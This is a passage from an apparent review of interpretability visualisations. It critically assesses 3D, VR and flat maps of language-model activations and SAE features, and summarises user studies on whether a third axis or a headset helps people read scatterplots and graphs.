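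The order of cells within a vector is just as arbitrary. Because the residual stream has no privileged basis, shuffling its coordinates and the matching weights would make the coloured blocks look different without changing the model's predictions. The scene shows the order of the calculations and the size of each step, but any shapes in the colours are artefacts of how the cells are ordered.

Three-dimensional scenes are mainly useful for teaching, where a reliable layout matters more than making discoveries. Even teaching may not require the third dimension, though. *Transformer Explainer*, by Cho, Kim and colleagues, runs a live GPT-2 inside a flat diagram for people without technical training, and lets them move between an overview and the individual calculations.

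### Model scenes in virtual reality

Developers have also built scenes that people view through a virtual-reality headset. *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* (Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter, 2023) reviews 18 papers, selected from 940 records found in five databases. Most of the systems in these papers show convolutional networks, which classify images. Such networks suit a three-dimensional scene better than language models do, because each layer produces a stack of small pictures called feature maps. Two of the axes correspond to positions in the original image, and only the order of the maps along the third is arbitrary.

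The designs vary widely. One system draws the layers as a conveyor belt that users can move and resize, and another arranges neurons in circles and lets users fly between them. A third turns the network's error and accuracy during training into sound.

The review was supposed to include only papers with empirical data, but three of the 18 are surveys, and its summaries report people's reactions to only five systems:

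| System | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meissler and colleagues, 2019 | 14 people, mostly new to these networks | They found it easy to use and more fun than desktop visualisations |
| Bellgardt and colleagues, 2020 | Machine-learning experts | They judged it helpful for professional work |
| Nagasaka and Izuhara, 2021 | Machine-learning engineers | They gave positive feedback on a prototype |
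| Queck and colleagues, 2022 | Five people, thinking aloud | It helped overall, but some could not tell how the input related to the feature maps |
| VanHorn and Çobanoğlu, 2022 | Non-experts building image classifiers | They built more accurate models, and fixed faulty ones faster, than with a drag-and-drop tool |

Only the last of these results includes a measured comparison with another tool, but the two tools differed in more than the headset, and VanHorn and Çobanoğlu think that people did better partly because they enjoyed themselves more. Meissler and colleagues left a proper comparison with a desktop version for a later study. Inkarbekov and colleagues list practical obstacles, including motion sickness, limited headset resolution and the mental effort of navigating. None of the five summaries mentions a language model.

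### Striatica and the third axis

*Striatica* (2026) is an interactive three-dimensional point cloud of the SAE features of GPT-2 Small, built by an independent researcher. The developer reports using it to identify several geometric properties that existing flat tools do not show. The announcement gives no evidence for this claim. It doesn't name the properties, explain how the tool computes its coordinates, or mention any check in the full 768-dimensional space.

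A third axis can reveal something that flat plots of the same coordinates miss. Suppose one group of features lies on the tilted plane $x + y + z = 0$ and another on $x + y + z = 1$. Plotting any two of the three coordinates mixes the groups completely, because each plane covers the whole plot. Someone who rotates the cloud will eventually see both planes edge-on, with a gap of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, between them. However, that view is itself a flat picture, and a flat plot with (1, 1, 1) as one of its axes would show the same gap. A property can therefore be invisible in existing flat tools only because they use other axes.

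Adding a third dimension to a PCA plot leaves the first two axes unchanged, but UMAP has to compute a new layout, with new distortions. A cluster that appears only in the three-dimensional UMAP plot could therefore be an artefact of that layout.

Whichever method a tool uses, three axes may capture very little of such a cloud's variance. If the features pointed in random directions in a 768-dimensional space, any three axes would capture about 3/768, or 0.4 per cent, of it. Real features are less evenly spread. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) compared the features of Gemma 2 2B with a cloud that spreads equally in every direction, and found that they varied much more along some directions than others. This unevenness was greatest in the middle layers. The paper measured it using the variances along all directions rather than a three-dimensional view.

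A cluster in a scene is also easy to check by computing cosines in the original space. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. If the members of a cluster had an average cosine of 0.3 with each other and near zero with other features, they would belong together regardless of how the tool drew them.

Two-dimensional maps of the same kind of data existed before Striatica. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes clustering the feature vectors from every layer of GPT-2 Small and drawing the clusters in two dimensions with UMAP. Researchers have also used two-dimensional plots to find circles of weekdays, months and years in GPT-2 Small. They clustered the features by cosine similarity, then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted those with PCA. The weekday and month circles appeared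 on the second and third principal components, and the year circle on the third and fourth. Isolating the right features probably did more to reveal these circles than a third axis would have, since a plot of all the features would have hidden them.

### A viewer that draws loops

Another web tool uses the activations of Llama 3 8B to draw a three-dimensional curve for a concept the user chooses, such as the days of the week. GPT-4o mini writes questions with known answers, such as "What day comes 3 days after Tuesday?" The tool records Llama's activation at the last token of each question, at a layer the user picks, and reduces it from 4,096 dimensions to 64. It then averages the activations that share an answer, fits a smooth curve through the averages, samples 300 points along the curve and projects them to three dimensions with PCA.

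With seven weekdays, at most seven of the 300 points are measurements. The rest come from the fitted curve, which must pass through the days in the right order. If the tool also joins Sunday back to Monday, any seven averages, even random ones, will give a closed loop. PCA then picks the axes that best display this curve, which tends to make it look tidier. The tool's developer raises a different concern, that questions about counting forwards and backwards through the week may themselves impose a cycle.

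A better test would leave out the curve and plot only the seven averages on two PCA axes, so the user could read off their order around the centre. Seven points can go round a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, so random averages would match the calendar only once in 360 attempts. The months offer another test, because Feucht and colleagues found no circle of months at the last token in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. If the viewer draws a neat loop for that layer, the loop probably comes from the fitting.

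### Flat maps of features

The best-documented maps of features are two-dimensional. They differ in what they project, which is easy to miss because the pictures look similar.

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a page from Google's PAIR group, plots 16,384 features as dots. The features come from Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. UMAP sets each dot's position, a clustering method sets its colour, and a language model names the clusters. Users can search for a feature or hover over a dot to read its label. Hussein and colleagues conclude that many of the features concern programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code.

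A reader could count the code features from their labels. The area they cover on the map is a poor substitute for this count, because UMAP evens out dense and sparse regions. The explanation is a reasonable guess, but the SAE also learned its dictionary from a sample of text, and a sample with more code would probably have produced more code features from the same model.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a similar map for a much larger model in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Features for formatting tokens and for phrases that recur in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, lie in isolated spots away from the main cloud. The post offers two explanations. Formatting tokens often have very long activation vectors, so their features might also be large and therefore far from the others. Alternatively, the model and the SAE might have memorised these phrases,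 which could change how they are represented. Scaling every feature to length one and redrawing the map would test the first explanation by removing differences in length.

The features in another cluster seem to make fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but when Goodfire published the post it had not yet checked whether they have different effects on the model. It had also removed about 3.5 per cent of the features, some because they were harmful and some because they never activated, so an empty patch on the map doesn't show that the model lacks a concept. The company retired the public demonstration in February 2026.

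*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also maps 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, but it positions them by their written descriptions. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, an OpenAI model turned each one into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and UMAP flattened those vectors. The layout does not use Gemma's own feature vectors, so two dots lie close together if their descriptions have similar meanings, even if the features point in unrelated directions. A wrong description also puts a feature in the wrong place.

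This is a sensible design for a search tool. The user types a concept, and a red pin marks where it falls on the map. The user can then check in other panels whether a feature's description is accurate. In one example, a user searched for "plant" and chose a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One panel ranks texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how well they match its description. A text about a factory ranked high on activation but low on the match, because the feature responds to the word "plant" in either sense. Its position among the environmental features doesn't show this. Raising the feature's strength then produced more botanical words in a story about a garden.

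Li and colleagues tested the system with 12 computer science students, who gave the six panels average ratings between 4.42 and 4.58 out of 5. Each student had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", but Li and colleagues published only ratings and comments, without a success rate or a comparison with another tool. One student complained that the map sometimes failed to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

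*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a UMAP of the feature vectors with a graph called a ball mapper. The ball mapper covers the vectors with balls of a fixed radius in the full space, makes each ball a node, and draws a line between two nodes if their balls share a point. For example, with the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a number line and a radius of 1.5, a ball around 0 contains 0 and 1, a ball around 2 contains 1, 2 and 3, and a ball around 10 contains only 10. The graph then has three nodes, and a line joins the first two because their balls both contain 1. The same procedure works in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's vectors.

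The graph showed that the UMAP had distorted the distance between two features about music albums, which were nearest neighbours in the full space. In the middle layers, UMAP drew two large clusters, while the ball mapper drew many smaller ones, which Yan and colleagues regard as a sign of more varied specialisation. The difference may come partly from a default setting that shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. Varying this limit would show how many of the small clusters depend on it.

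Maps of single features are not well suited to finding curves. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares features to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant, because each feature captures only part of a curved structure. The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku would appear on such a map as about ten dots, possibly far apart, with nothing to show that they belong to one curve.

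### What was measured and what was only seen

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the best argument that these maps are informative. If the descriptions of the features contained all the important information, the positions of the feature vectors should be random, and a UMAP of them should show no structure. The maps clearly do show structure, so the positions must hold further information.

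The argument applies only to maps of the vectors, since a map of descriptions would look organised even if the vectors were not. It also needs a control, because UMAP can show clusters in random data. One could run UMAP on the same number of random vectors, with the same variance in each direction as the real ones. If that map showed no clusters, the clusters in the real map would be better evidence.

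The claims made from these views have very different support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Feature clouds spread unevenly (*The Geometry of Concepts*) | Measured in all the dimensions |
| Two music-album features are nearest neighbours (Yan and colleagues) | Measured in the full space |
| The "plant" feature also responds to factories (Li and colleagues) | Measured activations, on a few texts |
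| Concepts split into two groups in the middle layers and later rejoin (Yan and colleagues) | Seen in the UMAP, and only partly supported by the ball mapper |
| Many features concern code (Hussein and colleagues) | Seen on the map, though easy to count |
| Formatting features lie apart from the rest (Goodfire) | Seen on the map, with both explanations untested |
| Weekdays form a loop in Llama 3 8B (the concept viewer) | Seen in a curve fitted to the averages |
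| Properties that flat tools do not show (Striatica) | Not stated in the announcement |

The measured claims are mostly narrower than the others, and none of them needed a third dimension.

### Filters and linked panels

A cloud of 16,000 dots is hard to use unless the user can hide most of them. Yan and colleagues start with 65,000 features per layer and by default show only those whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.5 to a word on a chosen list. One of their lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. The user can change the threshold, highlight one category against another, or draw a loop around some dots to list them. Like searching by description, filtering by description can hide relevant features whose descriptions are wrong.

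ConceptViz instead filters what it shows by zoom level. Zooming in replaces 10 clusters with 30 and then 90. Each smaller cluster has a colour close to its parent's, so the user can keep track of the region.

Linked panels matter even more, because they connect a dot to evidence that doesn't depend on its position. Goodfire has a viewer for human-preference training data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. It shows two flat UMAPs, one of the data and one of the features, and clicking on either shows details in a third panel. A badge marks whether a cluster of features tends to be active on the chosen or the rejected side, using a 95 per cent confidence interval so that small samples don't lead to strong claims. If a cluster favoured the chosen side in 8 of 10 prompts, a standard interval would run from 49 to 94 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected with no preference.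 With 80 of 100 prompts, it would run from 71 to 87 per cent.

Some tools also overlay the map with links computed in the full space. One map of about 30,000 token embeddings connects each token to the eight most similar ones in the original 768 dimensions, so a long link shows where the layout has placed similar tokens far apart. Users can switch between UMAP, t-SNE and PCA to see which groups remain when the method changes.

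### Rotation and automatic tours

Rotation is what lets a flat screen show depth, although it takes experiments to establish how well people judge depth in this way. If the scene turns by an angle $\theta$ about its vertical axis, a point's horizontal position on the screen becomes

$$s = x_1\cos\theta + x_3\sin\theta$$

Two groups that differ by one unit only on the third axis overlap when the scene is viewed along that axis. They appear 0.5 units apart after the scene is rotated 30 degrees, and a full unit apart after 90. If the groups differ only on a fifth axis, no rotation of the three-dimensional scene will separate them.

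An automatic tour removes this restriction. The mathematician Daniel Asimov described the idea, called the grand tour, in 1985. The computer moves smoothly through a long sequence of two-dimensional projections, mixing in the fourth, fifth and later axes the way rotation mixes in the third. As in a PCA plot, no frame can exaggerate the distance between two points. A tour of the six components that hold Haiku's counting curve would show the helix and the more complicated twist as views of a single object, which is difficult to grasp from 15 separate plots of component pairs. A UMAP layout can't be toured this way because it has no further axes to bring in.

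Tours are practical only for a small number of dimensions. At five seconds per pair of axes, touring all 15 pairs of six components takes 75 seconds, while touring all 294,528 pairs of GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates would take 17 days. Users therefore have to reduce the data with PCA first, which loses some information, or use software to search for the views with the clearest structure.

Such a search can find separation even between groups assigned at random. In 768 dimensions, up to 769 vectors can almost always be split perfectly into any two groups along some direction. A user who watches a tour until two colours separate is doing the same search by eye, more slowly. As with paths through the layers, the remedy is to choose the axes using half of the data and plot the other half, where randomly assigned groups will be thoroughly mixed.

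## Experiments comparing flat, three-dimensional and virtual-reality scatterplots

A 3D scene that users can rotate, or walk through in a headset, is only worth building if people can read the third axis. Researchers have tested this for more than 20 years and reached conflicting conclusions. After comparing 816 plots in 2013, researchers advised against using 3D to check clusters. In a 2020 experiment, people missed more clusters with a flat display than with any of three 3D displays.

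None of the studies described here tested interpretability researchers or used activations from a large language model. *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots* (Yang, Tompkin and colleagues, 2022) came closest, asking 32 people, mostly students, to judge activations from two small neural networks.

### Why depth is hard to read

On a flat screen, viewers have to infer depth from hints such as size, shading and which dot covers which. A headset adds stereo, a slightly different picture for each eye. The set-up of Yang and colleagues shows how small that addition is. Their headset displayed 21.5 pixels per degree, and the centre of the plot appeared 1.63 metres away. Moving a dot one centimetre sideways shifts its image by 0.35 degrees, or 7.6 pixels. Moving it one centimetre farther away changes the difference between the two eyes' pictures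 by about

$$\frac{e\,\Delta}{D^2} = \frac{0.063 \times 0.01}{1.63^2}\ \text{radians} \approx 0.014\ \text{degrees}$$

where $e$ is the distance between the eyes (about 6.3 centimetres), $\Delta$ is the movement and $D$ is the viewing distance. That is 0.3 of a pixel, so the signal for depth is about 26 times weaker than the signal for sideways position.

Rotation helps much more, because a 30-degree turn makes the same centimetre of depth span 3.8 pixels across the view. Rotation also works on an ordinary monitor.

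Because the cloud was about a metre deep, perspective also made the nearest dots look almost twice as wide as the farthest ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes groups harder to see, because people tend to group things of similar size. Orthographic projection avoids the problem by drawing every dot at the same size whatever its distance.

Near dots also hide far ones, and nine of the 32 participants said without prompting that this was a problem. Rotating the cloud uncovers some dots but covers others. Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory suggest in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* that clouds of separate points are perhaps one of the worst cases for 3D. Shadows and shading can reveal the shape of a surface, but they can't do this for separate points because the points don't form one.

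Even in flat plots, designers usually advise using no more than about a dozen colours for categories, and fewer for small dots. The ten image classes in one of Yang and colleagues' datasets are close to that limit, and the 32 layers of the smallest LLaMA are well past it. A light-to-dark scale can show the order of the layers, but neighbouring layers then look alike. Shading makes this worse in 3D because it darkens distant dots, changing the colours meant to identify them.

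### Finding clusters

Sedlmair and colleagues planned a user study, but a pilot with five people showed that the results depended much more on the dataset than on the person. They switched to having two trained coders assess many datasets. They collected 75 datasets, 31 real and the rest artificial, with between 3 and 159 dimensions and a median of 7. They reduced each dataset with up to four methods, including PCA and t-SNE, and drew every result as a flat scatterplot, a rotatable 3D scatterplot and a scatterplot matrix.

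Each coder spent about 80 hours rating how well every coloured class stood apart from the others, on a scale from 1 to 5. A display counted as clearly better than another if it raised at least one class by two points or more. The table gives the number of datasets in each category:

| Reduction method | One flat plot was enough | Matrix clearly better | 3D clearly better than both | No display showed a class |
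|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA only | 43 | 18 | 3 | 10 |
| t-SNE only | 49 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| All four methods | 63 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

(The first two rows add up to less than 75 because the methods failed on some datasets.)

The zero in the bottom row is surprising because 24 of the artificial datasets were meant to be the best possible case for 3D. Their classes wind around each other so that no linear flat projection can separate them. But t-SNE separated them on a flat plot, so trying another reduction method helped more than adding an axis.

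The scoring favoured flat plots. Ties went to them on the grounds that they take less time to read, which the study took from earlier research and did not measure. In the bottom row, each 3D plot also had to beat a matrix and flat plots from all four methods. Sedlmair was one of the coders, and the team had expected 3D to do badly. But the coders' ratings agreed well, even though one generally preferred 3D and the other preferred flat plots and matrices.

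The opposite result comes from Kraus, Weiler and colleagues, in *The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks* (2020). They built 32 datasets directly in three dimensions, with clusters shaped like balls, discs, spirals and doughnuts among 1,000 or 3,000 randomly placed points. The dots had no colours to mark the clusters. Eighteen people pointed out and counted the clusters in four displays:

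| Display | Median share of clusters missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat scatterplot matrix on a monitor | 16.7% | 90 seconds |
| Rotatable 3D plot on a monitor | 14.3% | 62 seconds |
| 3D plot on a virtual table, in a headset | 0% | 72 seconds |
| Room-sized 3D plot, in a headset | 0% | 75 seconds |

People missed significantly more clusters with the matrix than with any of the other displays. The first two medians are nearly the same, at one missed cluster in six and one in seven. No two displays differed significantly in time after correction for multiple tests.

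In the room-sized plot, where participants stood inside the data, they walked about twice as far as around the virtual table (32 metres against 17), and nine complained that they had no overview. Half of the participants liked the virtual table best, a third chose the 3D plot on the monitor, and nobody chose the matrix.

The results conflict mainly because the studies used different kinds of data. A 3D plot of three-dimensional data shows every dimension at once, while each panel of a scatterplot matrix leaves one out. Most of Sedlmair and colleagues' datasets had more than three dimensions, so both the flat and the 3D plots compressed them. Kraus and colleagues concede that their choice of data favoured 3D, and they expect a matrix to do better with more dimensions.

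The two studies also used different flat displays. Kraus and colleagues tested only a scatterplot matrix that could not be moved, not a single flat plot of the whole dataset. They ruled out PCA because it blurred two of the six clusters in an example, and t-SNE because its settings need adjusting for each dataset. A flat t-SNE plot might have separated their clusters, as it did the entangled classes in the other study, but this is uncertain because their data had thousands of noise points and no class colours.

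Colour also matters because a matrix shows the same cluster in several panels, and without colours the reader has to work out which shapes belong together. In Kraus and colleagues' recordings, people double-counted a cluster seven times with the matrix, two times with the 3D plot on the monitor, and never in virtual reality. Coloured classes would probably have prevented most of these mistakes.

The readers also differed in experience. Twelve of the 18 participants had little or no experience with scatterplot matrices, whereas the two coders had looked at hundreds. Kraus and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who knew matrices and those who didn't, but six experienced people are too few to reveal any but a large effect.

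Most activation maps resemble the data in Sedlmair and colleagues' 2013 study. The maps start from hundreds or thousands of dimensions and use colour to show known classes, such as attention and MLP outputs. The 2013 study is therefore the better guide for checking whether such classes separate.

### Judging distances

Finding clusters only requires seeing a gap, but estimating how far apart two points are requires an accurate position on every axis. *Immersive Analytics of Dimensionally-Reduced Data Scatterplots* (Wagner Filho, Rey and colleagues, 2017) tested this with voting records from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The researchers coded each deputy's vote on each proposition as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for an abstention or absence. They then used PCA to reduce the datasets from three four-year terms, which had 428, 451 and 619 dimensions.

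Twenty people used a flat plot of two components, a 3D plot of three components on a monitor, and the same 3D plot in a headset. They had to find the deputy closest to a given deputy, the party closest to a deputy, and the member of a party farthest from its official position. They also compared how loyal the members of two parties were.

Wagner Filho and colleagues measured errors in two ways. When they measured them in the three plotted components, the headset was significantly better than the flat plot on the first three tasks. When people looked for the closest deputy, the average error in virtual-space metres was 1.26 with the flat plot, 0.55 with 3D on the monitor and 0.16 with the headset. This comparison is unfair to the flat plot, which shows only two of the three components, so even someone who read it perfectly would make mistakes. The drop from 0.55 to 0.16 is more informative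 because both displays showed the same data, but the researchers report it only as a trend.

Most of the headset's advantage disappeared when errors were measured in the original data. The headset was significantly better only at finding the closest party. Errors in finding the closest deputy (p = 0.5) and the outlier (p = 0.7) did not differ significantly. So people read the third component accurately, but it added little information about the real distances between deputies. The flat plot was the fastest in every task.

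Other studies of distance give 3D some support. In 2013, Etemadpour, Monson and Linsen found that stereo virtual environments can improve the perception of distance, which helped people with tasks about small regions of a plot, according to *SPLOCIS* by Derksen, Diekel and colleagues. Yang and colleagues class that experiment among several with mixed results, and point out that its colours and shading differed between the monitor and virtual reality, so the display may not explain the whole difference. Derksen and colleagues also describe a study by Gracia and colleagues in which people judged distances more accurately in 3D but finished faster with flat plots.

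Sedlmair and colleagues describe an experiment by Westerman and Cribbin in which people searched for an item in flat and 3D plots. The flat plots worked as well as the 3D ones or better, even when they captured only 50 to 70 per cent as much of the variance. The extra information in the 3D plots apparently didn't make up for the effort of navigating them.

### How much a third axis can add

The voting result arises because two or three axes show very little of the variance when it is spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions, as in a cloud of random features. With 500 dimensions, two axes show 0.4 per cent of the variance and three show 0.6 per cent. The distance between two points is typically 6.3 per cent of its true value in the 2D plot and 7.7 per cent in the 3D plot, because it scales with the square root of the variance shown. Even someone who read the 3D plot perfectly would learn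 very little from it about which points are close together in the full space.

A helix with a radius of 1, four turns and a height of 2.45 has the same variance along each of its three axes, so two axes show 67 per cent of the total and all three show 100. From the end, the helix looks like a circle, and points one full turn apart overlap even though they are 0.61 apart in three dimensions. A flat view from the side separates the turns but shows a wave, which the reader has to combine with the circle to recognise a helix.

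Real data are usually somewhere in between, because PCA's leading components hold more than an equal share of the variance. The character-counting averages in Llama 3.1 8B fit almost entirely into three components, so a 3D plot is a sensible choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve needs six components, which can form 15 flat plots or 20 3D ones, so using 3D doesn't reduce the number of views.

Tian, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques*, measured the gain from a third axis directly. The team, which included the visualisation researcher Alexandru Telea, ran 29 reduction methods on eight datasets in both two and three dimensions. They scored each result from 0 to 1 on three measures. The third dimension raised them by these average amounts:

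| Measure | What lowers it | Average gain from the third dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Points that look like neighbours but aren't | 0.05 |
| Continuity | Real neighbours that the plot separates | 0.02 |
| Distance correlation | Distances in the wrong order | 0.03 |

For t-SNE and UMAP, which were among the best methods, the gain was negligible. The largest gain was for Hessian LLE, at about 12 per cent in trustworthiness and 8 per cent in continuity. No people took part in this comparison, so the scores measure the benefit of a third axis without accounting for mistakes in judging depth.

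Seven of the eight datasets had at most 30 dimensions. Tian and colleagues chose them partly because, if a third axis adds little to such data, it should add even less to data with more dimensions. The eighth, a collection of Reuters news texts, had 1,000 dimensions and needed 696 PCA components to capture 95 per cent of the variance.

The researchers also inspected the plots. On a wine dataset, almost every method showed the same patterns in two and three dimensions, and the 3D plots took longer to inspect because someone had to find a good viewpoint. For three of the 29 methods, the 3D plot showed two groups that were missing or unclear in the flat one. The researchers also report that some 3D plots encouraged people to explore further, a benefit that accuracy scores would not measure.

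### Estimating a network's accuracy by eye

Yang and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to interpretability because its scatterplots show activations. As a classifier improves, it tends to separate the classes in its last hidden layer, so a viewer should be able to estimate its accuracy from a plot of that layer.

The researchers trained two networks. One answered simple questions about short texts from the bAbI dataset, and its answers fell into six classes. The other sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They saved a copy of each network after every pass through the training data, so the copies ranged from poor to good. They then ran test examples through each copy, used t-SNE to reduce the last hidden layer's activations to two or three dimensions, and plotted each example as a dot coloured by its correct class. Each text plot had 1,000 dots and each image plot had 5,000.

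Participants looked at a plot for up to a minute and estimated the network's accuracy as a percentage. Each worked with only one of the two networks. They had all studied machine learning or used it in research, and saw eight examples first. The 3D plots varied in four ways:

- The participant used a monitor or a headset.
- The plot stayed still, or the participant could rotate it and move around it.
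- The drawing used perspective or orthographic projection.
- The dots had flat colours, simple shading, or more elaborate shading that darkens crowded areas.

With two networks, this makes 48 combinations. Flat plots added four more, one for each network on each device. Each person judged four plots in each of 26 conditions, which gave 3,320 usable answers.

The table shows how each change multiplied the average error and the time taken. Under the researchers' statistical model, each range in brackets has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true effect.

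| Change | Error multiplied by | Time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| From still to movable | 0.87 (0.81–0.94) | 1.80 (1.63–2.02) |
| From two dimensions to three | 1.11 (0.96–1.28) | 1.12 (1.03–1.24) |
| From monitor to headset | 0.99 (0.86–1.13) | 1.45 (1.28–1.65) |
| From orthographic to perspective | 1.00 (0.94–1.05) | 1.04 (1.00–1.08) |
| From simpler to richer shading | 0.97 (0.91–1.04) | 1.01 (0.96–1.06) |

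Only moving the plot clearly improved accuracy. It reduced error by about 13 per cent (from 10 percentage points to 8.7, for example), but answers took about 80 per cent longer. Answers also took 45 per cent longer with the headset than on the monitor, without a clear gain in accuracy. Moving the plot added more time in the headset than on the monitor, probably because walking and reaching are slower than using a mouse. Some of the extra time may have come from a fault that occasionally made the headset's screen flash.

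The third dimension probably made the estimates slightly worse, though the range includes a small improvement. Multiplying the first two rows together gives a rough comparison of the two usual choices, a still flat plot and a movable 3D plot. The 3D plot would have 3% less error but take twice as long.

The comparison between flat and 3D plots is the weakest part of the design. Each participant saw only eight flat plots but 96 in 3D, and the flat plots were always static. The study therefore shows that people read a 3D plot better when they can turn it, but it did not test whether zooming or panning helps them read a flat one.

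Combining depth cues did not reliably help. For image plots that people could move around in the headset, the estimated average error was 5.9–9.6 points without perspective and 6.8–10.9 points with it. These ranges largely overlap, and the researchers say they have only weak evidence that more cues can hurt. One possible cause is that the cues conflict. Shading makes distant dots darker and perspective makes them smaller, but a smaller dot isn't always darker.

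The displays also affected how people approached the task. About two-thirds of the participants said they looked at how much the colours mixed, and about half said they looked for separation between classes. Half of the participants changed strategy between sessions. Twelve people called virtual reality distracting or uncomfortable, and twelve called it helpful or entertaining.

It is unclear how far these results apply to interpretability. The task was to estimate a network's accuracy from a picture, which nobody needs to do because counting the correct answers is easier and exact. The researchers chose it because it has a right answer, which many questions about a model's internal workings lack. They also used t-SNE throughout, after finding that PCA gave indistinguishable clusters. The results therefore concern mixed and separated colours in t-SNE plots, and don't show how well people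 would recognise a helix or follow a path in a PCA plot.

Experienced readers might also do better than students. Sedlmair and colleagues cite a study of 36 people in which experts agreed with one another about the quality of flat projections, while novices didn't. However, this agreement doesn't show that the experts were right, and experts who share a theory about a model could agree on a wrong reading.

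### Many 3D plots in one virtual room

The 3D displays discussed so far each show a single set of three axes. Data with more dimensions has many such sets, so users need a way to choose among them. Derksen and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality system for this. Flat scatterplot matrices cover two walls and the floor of a virtual room. The space between them holds a 3D plot for every combination of three attributes, but these plots stay hidden until the user selects attributes from the matrices. The user can then pull out a copy of any plot and turn it by hand.

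Thirty-three people tried the system on artificial datasets with 40 points and five attributes. They had to find 3D plots with given attributes or patterns:

| What people had to find | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Three named attributes | 99% | 22 seconds |
| Correlations | 95% | 51 seconds |
| Two clusters | 97% | 38 seconds |
| One outlier | 87% | 74 seconds |
| No pattern | 91% | 30 seconds |

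Participants were right 94 per cent of the time overall, and nearly half of their mistakes involved choosing a plot that used the same attribute on more than one axis. Most participants felt little or no motion sickness.

The experiment shows that people can operate the system, but it did not compare the system with another display. A flat scatterplot matrix of five attributes has only ten different plots, and it would probably have been enough for the correlation task, because flat plots show correlations between pairs of attributes. Participants may have found some of the answers on the walls before opening a 3D plot.

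The data also had only five attributes, which give ten different sets of three. With 64 PCA components there would be 41,664 sets, and users would need software to suggest which plots to open.

### Following lines through a 3D graph

3D is easier to justify for graphs than for scatterplots. In a flat drawing of a large graph, many lines cross, and a reader following one line may switch to another at a crossing. Lines at different depths appear to cross only from certain viewpoints, so the reader can rotate the graph to separate two lines that seem to meet. The reader can then see where each line continues without judging its depth accurately.

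In *Reevaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* (2005), Ware and Mitchell tested how well people could identify paths in graphs shown on a very high-resolution stereo display. With both stereo and motion cues, unskilled people could do this in graphs of 333 nodes with an error rate below 10 per cent. Skilled people could do so in graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, about ten times as many as with a flat display.

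Yang and colleagues' review of earlier work describes two experiments, one on path tracing and one on interpreting 3D structures, in which motion alone helped more than stereo alone. In other studies, stereo combined with head tracking, which updates the view as the viewer moves, did better than motion alone. Better lighting made path tracing faster in a virtual environment. However, several graph studies found no difference between virtual reality and a monitor.

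This suggests trying 3D on attribution graphs, where a third axis could separate the many crossing lines without disturbing the layout by token and layer. In a fair test, people would trace known routes from a prompt token to the answer in both a flat graph and a 3D one with the same nodes and edges. The flat version should let users highlight a node's connections, as existing tools do, because highlighting may solve much of the same problem.
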